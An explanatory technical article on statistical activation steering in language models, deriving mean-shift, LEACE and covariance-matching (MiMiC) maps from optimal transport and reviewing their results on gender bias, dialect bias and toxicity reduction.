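# Reshaping the distribution of a language model's activations to change its output

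## Activations, their distributions and steering

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. A language model converts text into vectors (lists of numbers), passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Steering alters some of the vectors partway through this process and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Researchers have used it to make models less toxic, more truthful and less long-winded.

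One family of steering methods is statistical. The researcher runs two sets of texts through the model, such as toxic and harmless comments, records the activation vectors at a chosen point in the model, and fits a function that maps the first set of vectors onto the second. The model then applies this function whenever it generates text. Much of the theory comes from optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement.

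### One prompt through a transformer

Suppose the prompt is "My new neighbour is a". A transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes it in a fixed order of steps. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equations. The first step is to look up a vector for each token in a table. In Gemma2-2B, a small Google model often used in steering papers, these vectors have 2,304 coordinates.

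The vectors then go through the layers, each of which has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block consists of several heads. At the final "a", each head computes a weight for every position up to that one, with the weights adding up to one. It then takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions and adds the result to the vector at "a". This is how information about "neighbour" reaches the position from which the model predicts the next word. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the heads in a layer work independently and that their outputs add up. The feed-forward block handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one (typically four times as long), applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back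 to the original length.

Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds something to it, so every position carries a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}},$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of attention and of the feed-forward block. The sum matters a good deal for steering. If someone adds a vector to it at layer 10, that vector is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between has cancelled it. The layers in between have also taken the altered sum as their input, so their own contributions will have changed too.

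Modern models normalise the sum before passing it to each block. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. Llama 2 and similar models skip the subtraction. The next block's input therefore depends almost entirely on the vector's direction, and doubling the vector's length barely changes it.

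After the last layer, the position of "a" holds the last hidden vector, $h_L$. The model normalises this vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L), \qquad p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

The score $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$. The second formula, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities. If the logit of "nurse" is one unit higher than that of "thief", "nurse" is $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable. The model draws a token from these probabilities (or, in greedy decoding, takes the most probable one), appends it to the prompt, and runs again.

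### Where an edit can go

An activation is the vector that a layer or attention head computes for one token position, and any of these vectors can be edited. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers and sorts the places to edit by layer, component (the running sum, the output of a feed-forward or attention block, or a single head) and token position. Some methods edit activations at every token the model generates, and others only at the last token of the prompt.

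Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering software EasySteer, define steering generally as replacing the activation $h_{\ell,i}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ with $f(h_{\ell,i})$ when some condition holds. The function $f$ is the steering map. In the simplest case, $f(h) = h + \alpha v$, where the steering vector $v$ is the same for every activation and the number $\alpha$ is the strength.

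The location of an edit determines how much of the model processes it before the output. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, edited the last hidden vector of GPT-2 large at each generation step. Little besides the unembedding follows that vector, so the edit changes the next token's probabilities directly and affects later words only through the token the model picks. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, edited many layers at once. Their best results for reducing toxicity came from editing the outputs of normalisation layers in Gemma2-2B and attention outputs in Llama3-8B. Edits in these layers pass through all the remaining blocks, and attention heads at later positions also use the edited activations.

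### From a set of texts to a cloud of points

If we run a thousand toxic comments through a model and record one activation per comment at a fixed place, say the output of layer 14, we get a thousand points in a space of 2,304 dimensions. These points are a sample from the activation distribution of toxic text at that layer. A thousand harmless comments give another set of points. If the goal is to make the model less toxic, the toxic points are the source and the harmless points are the target.

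A comment has many tokens, though, and therefore many activations, so the researcher has to decide how to get one point out of it. Singh and colleagues took the activation of the last token, on the ground that in a left-to-right model only the last position has the whole sentence behind it. Rodríguez and colleagues averaged over the tokens. For a text $z_i$ with $T_i$ tokens, *Steering by Influence* (2026) writes this average, coordinate by coordinate, as

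$$\bar h_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} h(z_i, t).$$

The same comments give a different cloud under each choice. A cloud of last tokens depends on how the comments end, because a full stop produces a different vector from an insult. Averaging over tokens reduces this effect, but it also shrinks the cloud, because the average of forty loosely related vectors varies less than any one of them. During generation the map has to work on single tokens, whose vectors vary more than the averages.

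Singh and colleagues fitted their maps on last tokens but applied them at every step, and they suggested that this mismatch might explain why their method did not match the best toxicity reductions of the time. Rodríguez and colleagues compared fitting on last tokens with fitting on averages in Gemma2-2B. Fitting on last tokens cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.47%, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, fell from 53.1% to 48.5%. Fitting on averages left 0.70% of continuations toxic and MMLU accuracy at 51.9%. They considered averaging the better trade-off, which seems fair on those numbers, though the comparison covers one model and one task.

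### Moving one cloud onto another

If activations had only two coordinates, we could draw their distribution as a cloud of points on paper. The mean $\mu$ is the centre of the cloud, and the covariance matrix, $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[(h-\mu)(h-\mu)^\top]$, describes its shape. The diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, which measure how wide and how tall the cloud is. The off-diagonal entry is positive when the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together, which makes the cloud long and slanted.

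Let $P$ be the source distribution and $Q$ the target distribution. A map $T$ moves each point of the source cloud, and the distribution of the moved points is the pushforward of $P$ under $T$, written $T_\sharp P$. Ideally, $T_\sharp P = Q$.

A great many maps satisfy that condition. Suppose both clouds are round, with variance 1 in each coordinate, and their centres lie four units apart. Sliding every point four units to the right turns the source into the target. Sliding the cloud and then giving it half a turn about its new centre works just as well, since a round cloud looks the same after half a turn, even though the individual points have traded places. Optimal transport chooses between such maps by the average squared distance that a point travels:

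$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - T(h)\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad T_\sharp P = Q.$$

The plain slide has a transport cost of $4^2 = 16$. The slide with the half turn has a cost of 24, because each point also crosses to the opposite side of its cloud. The plain slide has the lowest cost of any map between these two clouds. The square root of the lowest cost, here 4, is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions.

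The map should move activations as little as possible because they hold information about much more than toxicity. Topic, grammar and the meaning of the sentence so far all affect where a point sits within its cloud, and the half turn would scramble that information. Singh and colleagues give the extreme case of a map that sends every activation to zero, which makes toxic and harmless text impossible to tell apart but also destroys everything else the activations contained. Squared distance is only a proxy for how much content a map preserves, because it counts a unit of movement the same in every direction, whereas movement in some directions may affect the rest of the model strongly and movement in others hardly at all.

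In practice, we only have samples from $P$ and $Q$. The problem these methods share is to take activations $a_1,\dots,a_n$ from source texts and $b_1,\dots,b_m$ from target texts, with no pairing between them, and find a map that makes the source sample resemble the target sample while changing each activation as little as possible. The map also has to give sensible results on activations outside the sample, since those are what it will be used on.

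The number of dimensions makes this hard. A covariance matrix for 2,304 coordinates has about 2.7 million distinct entries, and Rodríguez and colleagues typically had hundreds of texts to fit on. That is too little data to estimate an arbitrary map, so every method is restricted to certain kinds of map, and the methods differ mainly in which kinds they exclude.

### How a constant shift can overshoot

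The most restricted map is a constant shift, $T(h) = h + \mu_Q - \mu_P$, which adds a steering vector equal to the difference between the two means. Singh and colleagues prove that no affine map matches the means with a smaller average squared change. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) notes that when the two distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with equal covariances, this shift is the optimal transport map between them, so it matches the whole distributions as well as their means.

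A shift alone can't match the source cloud to the target when their widths differ. For example, the source might be an ellipse centred at 1 on the horizontal axis with a standard deviation of 2 in that direction, and the target an equally tall ellipse centred at 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The difference of means is 4, so the shift moves every point four units to the right but leaves the cloud twice as wide as the target. An affine map can also halve the cloud's width, by sending $x$ to $5 + \tfrac12(x-1)$.

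| Horizontal position in the source | After the constant shift | After shift and squeeze |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 |

About 95% of the target lies between 3 and 7. The shift moves the right-hand point to 9 and leaves the left-hand point at 1, both far from almost all of the target. If both clouds are Gaussian, roughly a third of the shifted points fall outside the range from 3 to 7. If the source were narrow and the target broad, the shifted points would bunch up in the middle of the target.

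Rodríguez and colleagues found that the standard deviations of individual coordinates in Gemma2-2B's activations differ between toxic and non-toxic sentences. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026), a paper on shortening the reasoning that models write before an answer, also objects that adding the same steering vector to every activation aligns only the means. It is less clear whether the remaining mismatch in spread does much harm to the text. In Rodríguez and colleagues' toxicity tests, shifting only the mean worked about as well as their own map, which also rescales the activations.

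The strength $\alpha$ of a steering vector also has no natural upper limit, and a large value pushes points past the target even when the widths match. Rodríguez and colleagues instead use $(1-\lambda)h + \lambda T(h)$, where a strength of $\lambda = 0$ leaves the activation $h$ unchanged and $\lambda = 1$ replaces it with its edited value $T(h)$.

### Where the methods came from

One of the work's two older roots is concept erasure, which removes a property from a model's vectors so that a classifier can no longer detect it. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues did early work on this in 2016, with gender bias in word vectors. By 2023, Nora Belrose and colleagues had a formula, LEACE, for the smallest affine change that prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept.

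The other origin of this work is the steering vector. In 2022, Nishant Subramani and colleagues optimised a separate vector for each sentence. A year later, Alexander Turner and colleagues took the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts, and Nina Panickssery (then Rimsky) and colleagues averaged such differences over a dataset. Kenneth Li and colleagues added vectors to selected attention heads to make answers more truthful.

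In 2024, Singh and colleagues treated steering as a change to the distribution of a model's activations. They use "representation surgery" to mean applying a function to a model's internal vectors, and they distinguish erasing a concept from steering. A model that has lost the concept of toxicity may no longer separate toxic text from harmless text, and could even produce more toxic text. Steering moves the toxic activations to where the harmless ones lie. One of their maps matches the means of the two distributions. The other also matches the covariances, which makes it the optimal transport map if both distributions are Gaussian. Later that year, Rodríguez and colleagues based their method, Activation Transport (AcT), on optimal transport and showed that many earlier methods are affine maps applied to each coordinate.

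Results from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest, because GPT-2 large, Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B are small, old models by 2026 standards. The maps have become more elaborate since then. For instance, *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) moves activations over the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, along a path that depends on the query. The test models have changed less, and *One Vector or Many?* still uses Gemma-2-2B and the similarly sized Granite-3.1-2B.

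### The tests

Most toxicity results use RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that Samuel Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. The model continues each opening, and an automatic scorer rates the continuation. Singh and colleagues used Perspective API, an online service that estimates the probability that a person would find a text toxic. They sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts and reported the average of each prompt's highest score ("expected maximum toxicity") and the share of continuations scoring above 0.5. Rodríguez and colleagues used 1,000 prompts and two other scorers, a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa and a chat model prompted to answer yes or no. On unedited Gemma2-2B, the classifier flagged 4.2% of continuations and the chat model flagged 13.4%, so toxicity figures from different scorers are not comparable.

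TruthfulQA consists of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. Its MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model gives the one correct option a higher probability than any wrong option. MC2 is the total probability the model gives to the true answers divided by the total it gives to all the listed answers, averaged over questions. True\*Info scores the model's free-form answers. It multiplies the share that a judge rates true by the share rated informative, so a model cannot score well by always declining to comment.

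MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from school to professional level. Steering papers mostly use it to check whether changing a model's behavior, such as making it more polite, has also damaged its knowledge.

Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and perplexity turns that product into an average per token:

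$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big).$$

A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower perplexity means the model gave the text a higher probability. Perplexity depends on both the scoring model and the text, and Rodríguez and colleagues report two measurements. In the first, the edited model scored 20,000 fixed Wikipedia sentences, which shows whether the edit made it worse at predicting ordinary prose. In the second, a separate model, Mistral-7B, scored sentences the edited model wrote, which gives a rough idea of whether they still read like normal text.

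## Matching the mean and covariance

Singh and colleagues derived their steering maps from the theory of concept erasure, which gives an exact condition for when a linear classifier can no longer detect a concept.

### When a concept counts as erased

Each activation $h$ has a label $Z$, equal to 1 if it comes from a toxic text and 0 if it comes from a harmless one. A linear probe predicts $Z$ from a weighted sum of the coordinates of $h$. In *LEACE* (2023), Nora Belrose and colleagues consider a concept erased when no linear probe has a lower expected loss than a constant guess. This must hold for every convex penalty for wrong predictions, such as the log loss of logistic regression. They call this condition linear guardedness.

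The best constant guess does as well as any linear probe exactly when the two classes have the same mean activation. If the means are equal, a linear probe has the same average score on both classes. Because the loss is convex, replacing every score with that average can't raise the expected loss, and a probe that always outputs the average is a constant guess. If the means differ, a probe with a small weight along the difference between them has a lower log loss than the best constant guess.

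*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this guarantee does not cover ranking, since a linear score can still rank one class above the other when their means are equal. For example, suppose a probe gives every harmless text a score of 0, and gives 90% of toxic texts a score of 1 and the other 10% a score of −9. Both classes average 0, yet a toxic text outscores a harmless one 90% of the time.

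### The LEACE formula

Many maps make the two means equal. LEACE is the affine map that does so with the smallest average squared change to the activations:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(h-\mu), \qquad W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of all the activations, toxic and harmless together, and $^{+}$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which is the ordinary inverse when one exists. The map subtracts the mean and multiplies by $W$, which "whitens" the activations, giving them variance 1 in every direction. The matrix $\Pi$ then keeps only the part of the whitened activation that is correlated with the label. It does this by projecting onto the column space of $W\Sigma_{hZ}$, where $\Sigma_{hZ}$ holds the covariance of each activation coordinate with the label. Multiplying by $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening, and the map subtracts the result from the original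 activation.

With only two classes, $\Sigma_{hZ}$ points along the difference between the class means, $\delta = \mu_Q - \mu_P$. If $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the formula then simplifies to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta .$$

Every activation slides along the line that joins the two means, by an amount that depends on where it started.

Belrose and colleagues show why the whitening matters with a small example. It has four equally likely activations: $(1,2)$ and $(-1,0)$ with label $+1$, and $(1,0)$ and $(-1,-2)$ with label $-1$. The second coordinate is always the first plus the label. LEACE erases the label by replacing the second coordinate with a copy of the first, which moves the activations by a mean squared distance of 1. The copy contains no information about the label, and it keeps the part of the second coordinate that can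 be predicted from the first. The more obvious method, setting the second coordinate to zero, also erases the label but moves the activations by a mean squared distance of 2.

Singh and colleagues restate the formula with $\Sigma^{1/2}$ in place of $W$ and its inverse in place of $W^{+}$, apparently by mistake. The swapped version still makes the class means equal, but it no longer makes the smallest change. On the same four points, it replaces the second coordinate with minus half the first, a mean squared change of 3.25.

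Larger edits than necessary can make a model's predictions much worse. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of several language models. They fitted the layers in order, because an edit to one layer changes the activations that reach the next. The loss of LLaMA-7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL, an older method that uses an orthogonal projection and ignores correlations between coordinates. Both methods leave linear probes unable to detect part of speech at the edited layers, so Belrose and colleagues attribute the extra loss under SAL to damage to other information. Erasing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69.

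### Why erasing toxicity need not reduce it

LEACE moves both class means to the overall mean, which stays the same. If half the texts are toxic, the toxic and harmless activations each move halfway towards the other class on average.

Erasure is suitable when the goal is to remove a model's access to a concept. For instance, an employer might want a classifier that sorts biographies by profession to have no access to gender. But erasing the distinction between toxic and harmless text would not necessarily make a model write harmless text. Singh and colleagues warn that erasure could even increase toxicity, but they did not test this because they left LEACE out of their toxicity experiments.

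A steering map in this sense changes only the source activations and leaves the target activations unchanged. Applying it therefore requires knowing which activations belong to the source. The labels provide this for the fitting data, but during generation it has to be predicted.

### Why the smallest edit is a constant shift

Suppose we only ask that the source mean land on the target mean. Let $D = T(h) - h$ be the displacement of a source activation under some map $T$. The average displacement has to be $\mu_Q - \mu_P$, whatever the map. We can split the average squared displacement into two parts:

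$$\mathbb{E}\lVert D\rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbb{E}D\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert D-\mathbb{E}D\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \lVert \mu_Q-\mu_P\rVert^2 .$$

The second part measures how much the displacement varies from one activation to another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when every activation moves by the same vector. The map that matches the means while moving the activations least is therefore $T(h) = h + \mu_Q - \mu_P$, the difference-of-means steering vector. Singh and colleagues prove this for affine maps with Lagrange multipliers. The argument above also covers nonlinear maps, so they can't match the means with less movement either.

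The proof justifies steering vectors, but only under a weak requirement. A steering vector moves every source activation by the same amount, so the differences between activations don't change. The distribution therefore keeps its covariance, its skew and any clusters. A nonlinear probe could still use these features to identify the shifted toxic activations, and so could the model's later layers, which are also nonlinear.

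### The map that also matches the covariance

An affine map that sends the source mean to the target mean has the form

$$T(h) = \mu_Q + A\,(h-\mu_P).$$

The moved cloud has covariance $A\Sigma_P A^\top$, so matching the covariance means choosing $A$ such that $A\Sigma_P A^\top = \Sigma_Q$. Many matrices satisfy this equation, because we can also rotate the cloud on the way without changing its final shape. To choose between them, we expand the cost:

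$$\mathbb{E}\lVert T(h)-h\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu_Q-\mu_P\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_P + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_Q - 2\operatorname{tr}(A\Sigma_P),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on $A$, so the cheapest map is the one with the largest $\operatorname{tr}(A\Sigma_P)$.

Now write $M = \Sigma_P^{1/2}A\,\Sigma_P^{1/2}$. This matrix has the trace we want to maximise, and the condition on $A$ becomes $MM^\top = K$, with $K = \Sigma_P^{1/2}\Sigma_Q\Sigma_P^{1/2}$. Every solution has the form $M = K^{1/2}R$, where $R$ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. If we choose axes along which $K^{1/2}$ is diagonal, with entries $k_i \ge 0$, the trace is $\sum_i k_i R_{ii}$. No entry of a rotation matrix exceeds 1, so the trace is largest when $R$ is the identity, which means no rotation at all. Undoing the substitution gives

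$$A = \Sigma_P^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\,\Sigma_Q\,\Sigma_P^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma_P^{-1/2}.$$

This matrix is symmetric and positive, so it stretches or squeezes the cloud along perpendicular axes without turning it. It is the only symmetric positive matrix with $A\Sigma_P A = \Sigma_Q$. Singh and colleagues call the resulting map MiMiC, for "Minimally Modified Counterfactuals". Their proof concludes that the conditions on the mean and covariance already determine $A$, which overlooks the choice of $R$, but their formula is correct.

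The same formula was already known in optimal transport. A Gaussian distribution is determined by its mean and covariance, and an affine map turns one Gaussian into another, so if both clouds are Gaussian, $T$ carries the source exactly onto the target. Martin Knott and Cyril Smith showed in 1984 that it does so with the smallest possible mean squared distance between each point and its image. *Gaussian Optimal Transport Beyond Brenier's Theorem* (2025) proves that the symmetric positive map is the unique optimum if the source varies in every direction, even in spaces with infinitely many dimensions. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) gives the minimum mean squared distance as the squared distance between the means plus a term for the difference between the covariances, which is zero when the covariances are equal.

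Real activations are not Gaussian. MiMiC still matches their mean and covariance to the target's, but the moved cloud can differ from the target in every other respect. *Measuring Optimal Transport in Transformer Depth* (2026) gives some idea of how much this can leave out. It fitted the Gaussian map between the clouds of activations before and after a transformer layer. At the exit of Pythia-160m, a small language model, the map explained 39% of the movement. That figure describes one layer's normal operation, and toxic and harmless text may not differ in a similar way.

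### A worked example

Let the source have mean $(0,0)$ and the target mean $(3,1)$, with covariances

$$\Sigma_P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_Q=\begin{pmatrix}8&6\\6&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The source is an upright ellipse. The target is long and thin and slants up to the right, since its two coordinates have a correlation of 0.95. The square root of $\Sigma_P$ has 1 and 2 on its diagonal, so

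$$K=\begin{pmatrix}8&12\\12&20\end{pmatrix},\qquad K^{1/2}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The product $A\Sigma_P A$ equals $\Sigma_Q$, as required. The matrix $A$ stretches the cloud by a factor of about 2.6 along the slanting axis and squeezes it to about 0.38 of its width perpendicular to that axis.

| Source activation | After the mean shift | After matching mean and covariance |
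|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (1, 2) | (4, 3) | (7, 4) |
| (1, −2) | (4, −1) | (3, 0) |

The last row shows where the shift fails. The point $(1,-2)$ is typical of the source, one standard deviation from the mean in each coordinate. The shift sends it to $(4,-1)$, to the side of the thin target ellipse. If the target is Gaussian, only about one in two thousand of its points is that far out. MiMiC sends the point to $(3,0)$, which is as typical of the target as $(1,-2)$ is of the source.

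Matching the covariance as well as the mean requires moving the activations farther. The mean squared distance moved is $3^2+1^2=10$ for the shift and 16 for MiMiC, because changing the shape of the cloud adds 6. Only experiments can show whether the model responds to the cloud's shape, and so whether the extra movement is worthwhile.

### Estimating the covariances

The formula for $A$ contains the inverse of $\Sigma_P^{1/2}$, which exists only if the source cloud has some width in every direction. When the covariance is estimated from $n$ activations, the estimated cloud has width in at most $n-1$ independent directions. Five hundred toxic comments in a space of 2,304 dimensions therefore leave at least 1,805 directions with zero width, which no matrix can stretch to a positive width. Directions with a tiny estimated width are nearly as bad, because noise in the estimate may make the map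 stretch them enormously.

One remedy is to use fewer dimensions. For their work on biographies, Singh and colleagues reduced the activations of Llama2-7b to 768 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Another is to pull the estimates towards a round cloud. *From Suppression to Repair* (2026) applies the Gaussian map to vision-language models that describe objects missing from the picture, and before computing the map it replaces each estimated covariance $\hat\Sigma$ by

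$$(1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma + \rho\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma}{k}\,I + \epsilon I,$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. The small $\epsilon$ guarantees that an inverse exists. As $\rho$ approaches 1, both clouds become round and the map turns into a shift followed by a uniform stretch. In the worked example, that stretch would be by a factor of about 1.6 in every direction, and the slant of the target would play no part in it. A third option is to ignore the correlations altogether and rescale each coordinate on its own, as Rodríguez and colleagues do.

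The full matrix may not be the best choice when data are scarce. Wehner and colleagues report that several papers found matrices more effective than vectors, but that matrices required more computation or somewhat reduced text quality. They also describe a toy classification study in which more expressive steering functions could control harder tasks, while simple ones did well with little data.

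### Bias by neighbours

Even after a linear probe fails, activations of the same class may still sit close together. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg noticed this in 2019 in word vectors from which other researchers had supposedly removed gender. Singh and colleagues measure the tendency by comparing two average squared distances, one between pairs of source activations and one between a source activation and a target activation:

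$$\mathcal{B} = \Big|\;\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert^2-\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert^2\;\Big|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the source and $Y$ is a draw from the target. They call $\mathcal{B}$ the expected bias by neighbours.

The average squared distance is $2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_P$ between two source activations and $\lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_P+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_Q$ between a source and a target activation. In the worked example these are 10 and 28. The mean shift reduces the second to 18, so source activations are still much closer to each other on average than to target activations. After MiMiC both distances are 26 and the bias is zero. The distances become equal for any two distributions, Gaussian or not, because MiMiC gives the source the same mean and covariance as the target.

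However, an average over all pairs is a poor guide to the nearest ones. For example, eight tight bunches of points could be spaced evenly around a circle, alternating between source and target. If the bunches all have the same small spread, the two classes have the same mean and covariance, so $\mathcal{B}=0$ and MiMiC would not move the points. Yet every point's nearest neighbours belong to its own class. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that such local structure may survive, and checked for it in their experiments.

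### Gender in biographies

Their main test of bias used Bios, a collection of short web biographies, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions. They took an activation for each biography from the last layer of BERT-base, GPT-2 or Llama2-7b. A small neural network classified each activation as male or female, with 96.8% accuracy on held-out data for one of the models. The steering map moved the activations classified as male towards the female ones. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the profession from the edited activations.

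Singh and colleagues measure bias as the gap in true positive rates between men and women. For nurses, this gap is the share of male nurses whom the classifier identifies as nurses minus the same share for female nurses. The overall measure is the root mean square of the gaps for all 28 professions.

| | BERT gap | BERT accuracy | GPT-2 gap | GPT-2 accuracy | Llama2 gap | Llama2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
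| No edit | 0.155 | 79.9% | 0.168 | 67.6% | 0.143 | 78.6% |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 79.7% | 0.093 | 67.0% | 0.133 | 79.5% |
| Mean matching | 0.141 | 79.7% | 0.094 | 67.0% | 0.139 | 79.7% |
| Mean and covariance | 0.093 | 78.5% | 0.070 | 66.0% | 0.085 | 78.3% |

Matching the covariance left the smallest gap for all three models, but accuracy was about one percentage point lower than when matching the mean. It also did better than a method by Ruicheng Xian and colleagues that adjusts the classifier's predictions afterwards. That method left a gap of 0.146 for BERT and lowered accuracy to 74.2%.

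LEACE and mean matching give almost the same results, which makes sense because both make the male and female means equal. A linear classifier remains biased after that because the gap depends on differences between men and women within each profession, and equal means overall do not imply equal means among nurses or among surgeons. Belrose and colleagues found something similar in their experiment with BERT. Erasing gender reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the profession classifier on the erased activations raised it to 0.158.

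Singh and colleagues took 1,000 random biographies and counted how many of each one's nearest neighbours had the same gender. After matching the covariance, about 52% of the 128 nearest neighbours did. They treat 52% as the chance level because 52% of the biographies are of men. But two random biographies would have the same gender 50.1% of the time, so slight clustering by gender may remain, though less than after matching only the mean.

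### Dialect and sentiment

In another experiment, the advantage of matching the covariance disappeared. Singh and colleagues used tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, labelled positive or negative by their emojis. They built ten subsets with equal numbers of each dialect and each sentiment. The share of African-American English tweets that were positive ranged from 50% in the most balanced subset to 95% in the most skewed. They moved Llama2-7b's activations for Standard American English towards those for African-American English and trained a classifier to predict sentiment.

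Without steering, the gap between the dialects grew from 0.064 in the balanced subset to 0.193 in the most skewed one. In the most skewed subset, matching the mean reduced the gap to 0.069, and matching the covariance reduced it to 0.086. Neither map was consistently better across the ten subsets.

In the most skewed subset, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 64.7% under both maps, according to the full results in their appendix. (Their main text gives somewhat different accuracies, including 63.5% for this subset.) They call the effect on accuracy moderate, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 26 points. In this subset, 95% of the source tweets are negative and 95% of the target tweets are positive, so the difference between the dialects' means is also largely a difference in sentiment. A map that moves one dialect onto the other therefore removes much of the information the classifier needs.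 The same could happen in any steering experiment whose source and target texts differ in more than the intended property. For example, if the toxic comments are shorter or more often about politics, the map will reflect those differences too.

### Toxic text from GPT-2

Singh and colleagues tested generation with GPT-2 large. They fitted both maps on a public collection of comments with human toxicity labels. During generation, they edited the last hidden vector only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the harmless one, which worked better for them than using a trained classifier to decide when to edit. They measured fluency by the perplexity of the continuations under GPT-2 XL, a larger model.

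| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Share of toxic continuations | Perplexity of continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.39 | 25% | 24.7 |
| Mean matching | 0.33 | 16% | 28.0 |
| Mean and covariance | 0.29 | 9% | 30.7 |
| PPLM | 0.38 | 24% | 32.6 |
| DAPT | 0.27 | 9% | 30.3 |
| GeDi | 0.24 | 6% | 48.1 |
| UDDIA | 0.24 | 4% | 26.8 |
| Goodtriever | 0.22 | 4% | 27.1 |
| DExperts | 0.21 | 2% | 27.2 |

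Both maps reduced toxicity, and matching the covariance helped. But five of the six older methods had lower expected maximum toxicity than either map, and three of those (UDDIA, Goodtriever and DExperts) also produced more fluent text. DExperts, which combines the model's predictions with those of two other models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text, left only 2% of continuations toxic. DAPT, which trains the model further on non-toxic text, performed about as well as matching the covariance. Singh and colleagues point out that the older methods need extra training or gradient calculations during generation, while an affine map needs only a matrix multiplication. They took the figures for the older methods from an earlier paper by Luiza Pozzobon and colleagues rather than running the methods again.

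The samples in the appendix are mixed. Given a prompt about buying a coat because "it's minus 10 million degrees", the unedited model swore, while the edited model continued with "Fahrenheit" and some remarks about the cold. Another continuation from the edited model ended in "climate science science science".

They also applied the maps to every vector, toxic or not. This time they also measured the model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

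| Map and where it applies | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity of continuations | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.39 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Mean, vectors nearer the toxic mean | 0.33 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Mean, all vectors | 0.28 | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| Mean and covariance, vectors nearer the toxic mean | 0.29 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Mean and covariance, all vectors | 0.17 | 36.4 | 54.0 |

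Matching the covariance everywhere gave the lowest toxicity of any method they considered, including DExperts, but it more than doubled the perplexity on Wikipedia, so they left it out of their main comparison.

The worked example suggests why the covariance map does so much more harm than the mean shift to vectors that were already harmless. The mean shift moves every activation by $(3,1)$, a squared displacement of 10. MiMiC multiplies an activation's offset from the source mean by $A$, then adds the target mean. Because $A$ is fitted to source activations, the fit doesn't limit how far the map moves target activations. Here it moves the target mean from $(3,1)$ to $(10,5)$, and the squared displacement averaged over the target cloud is 98.

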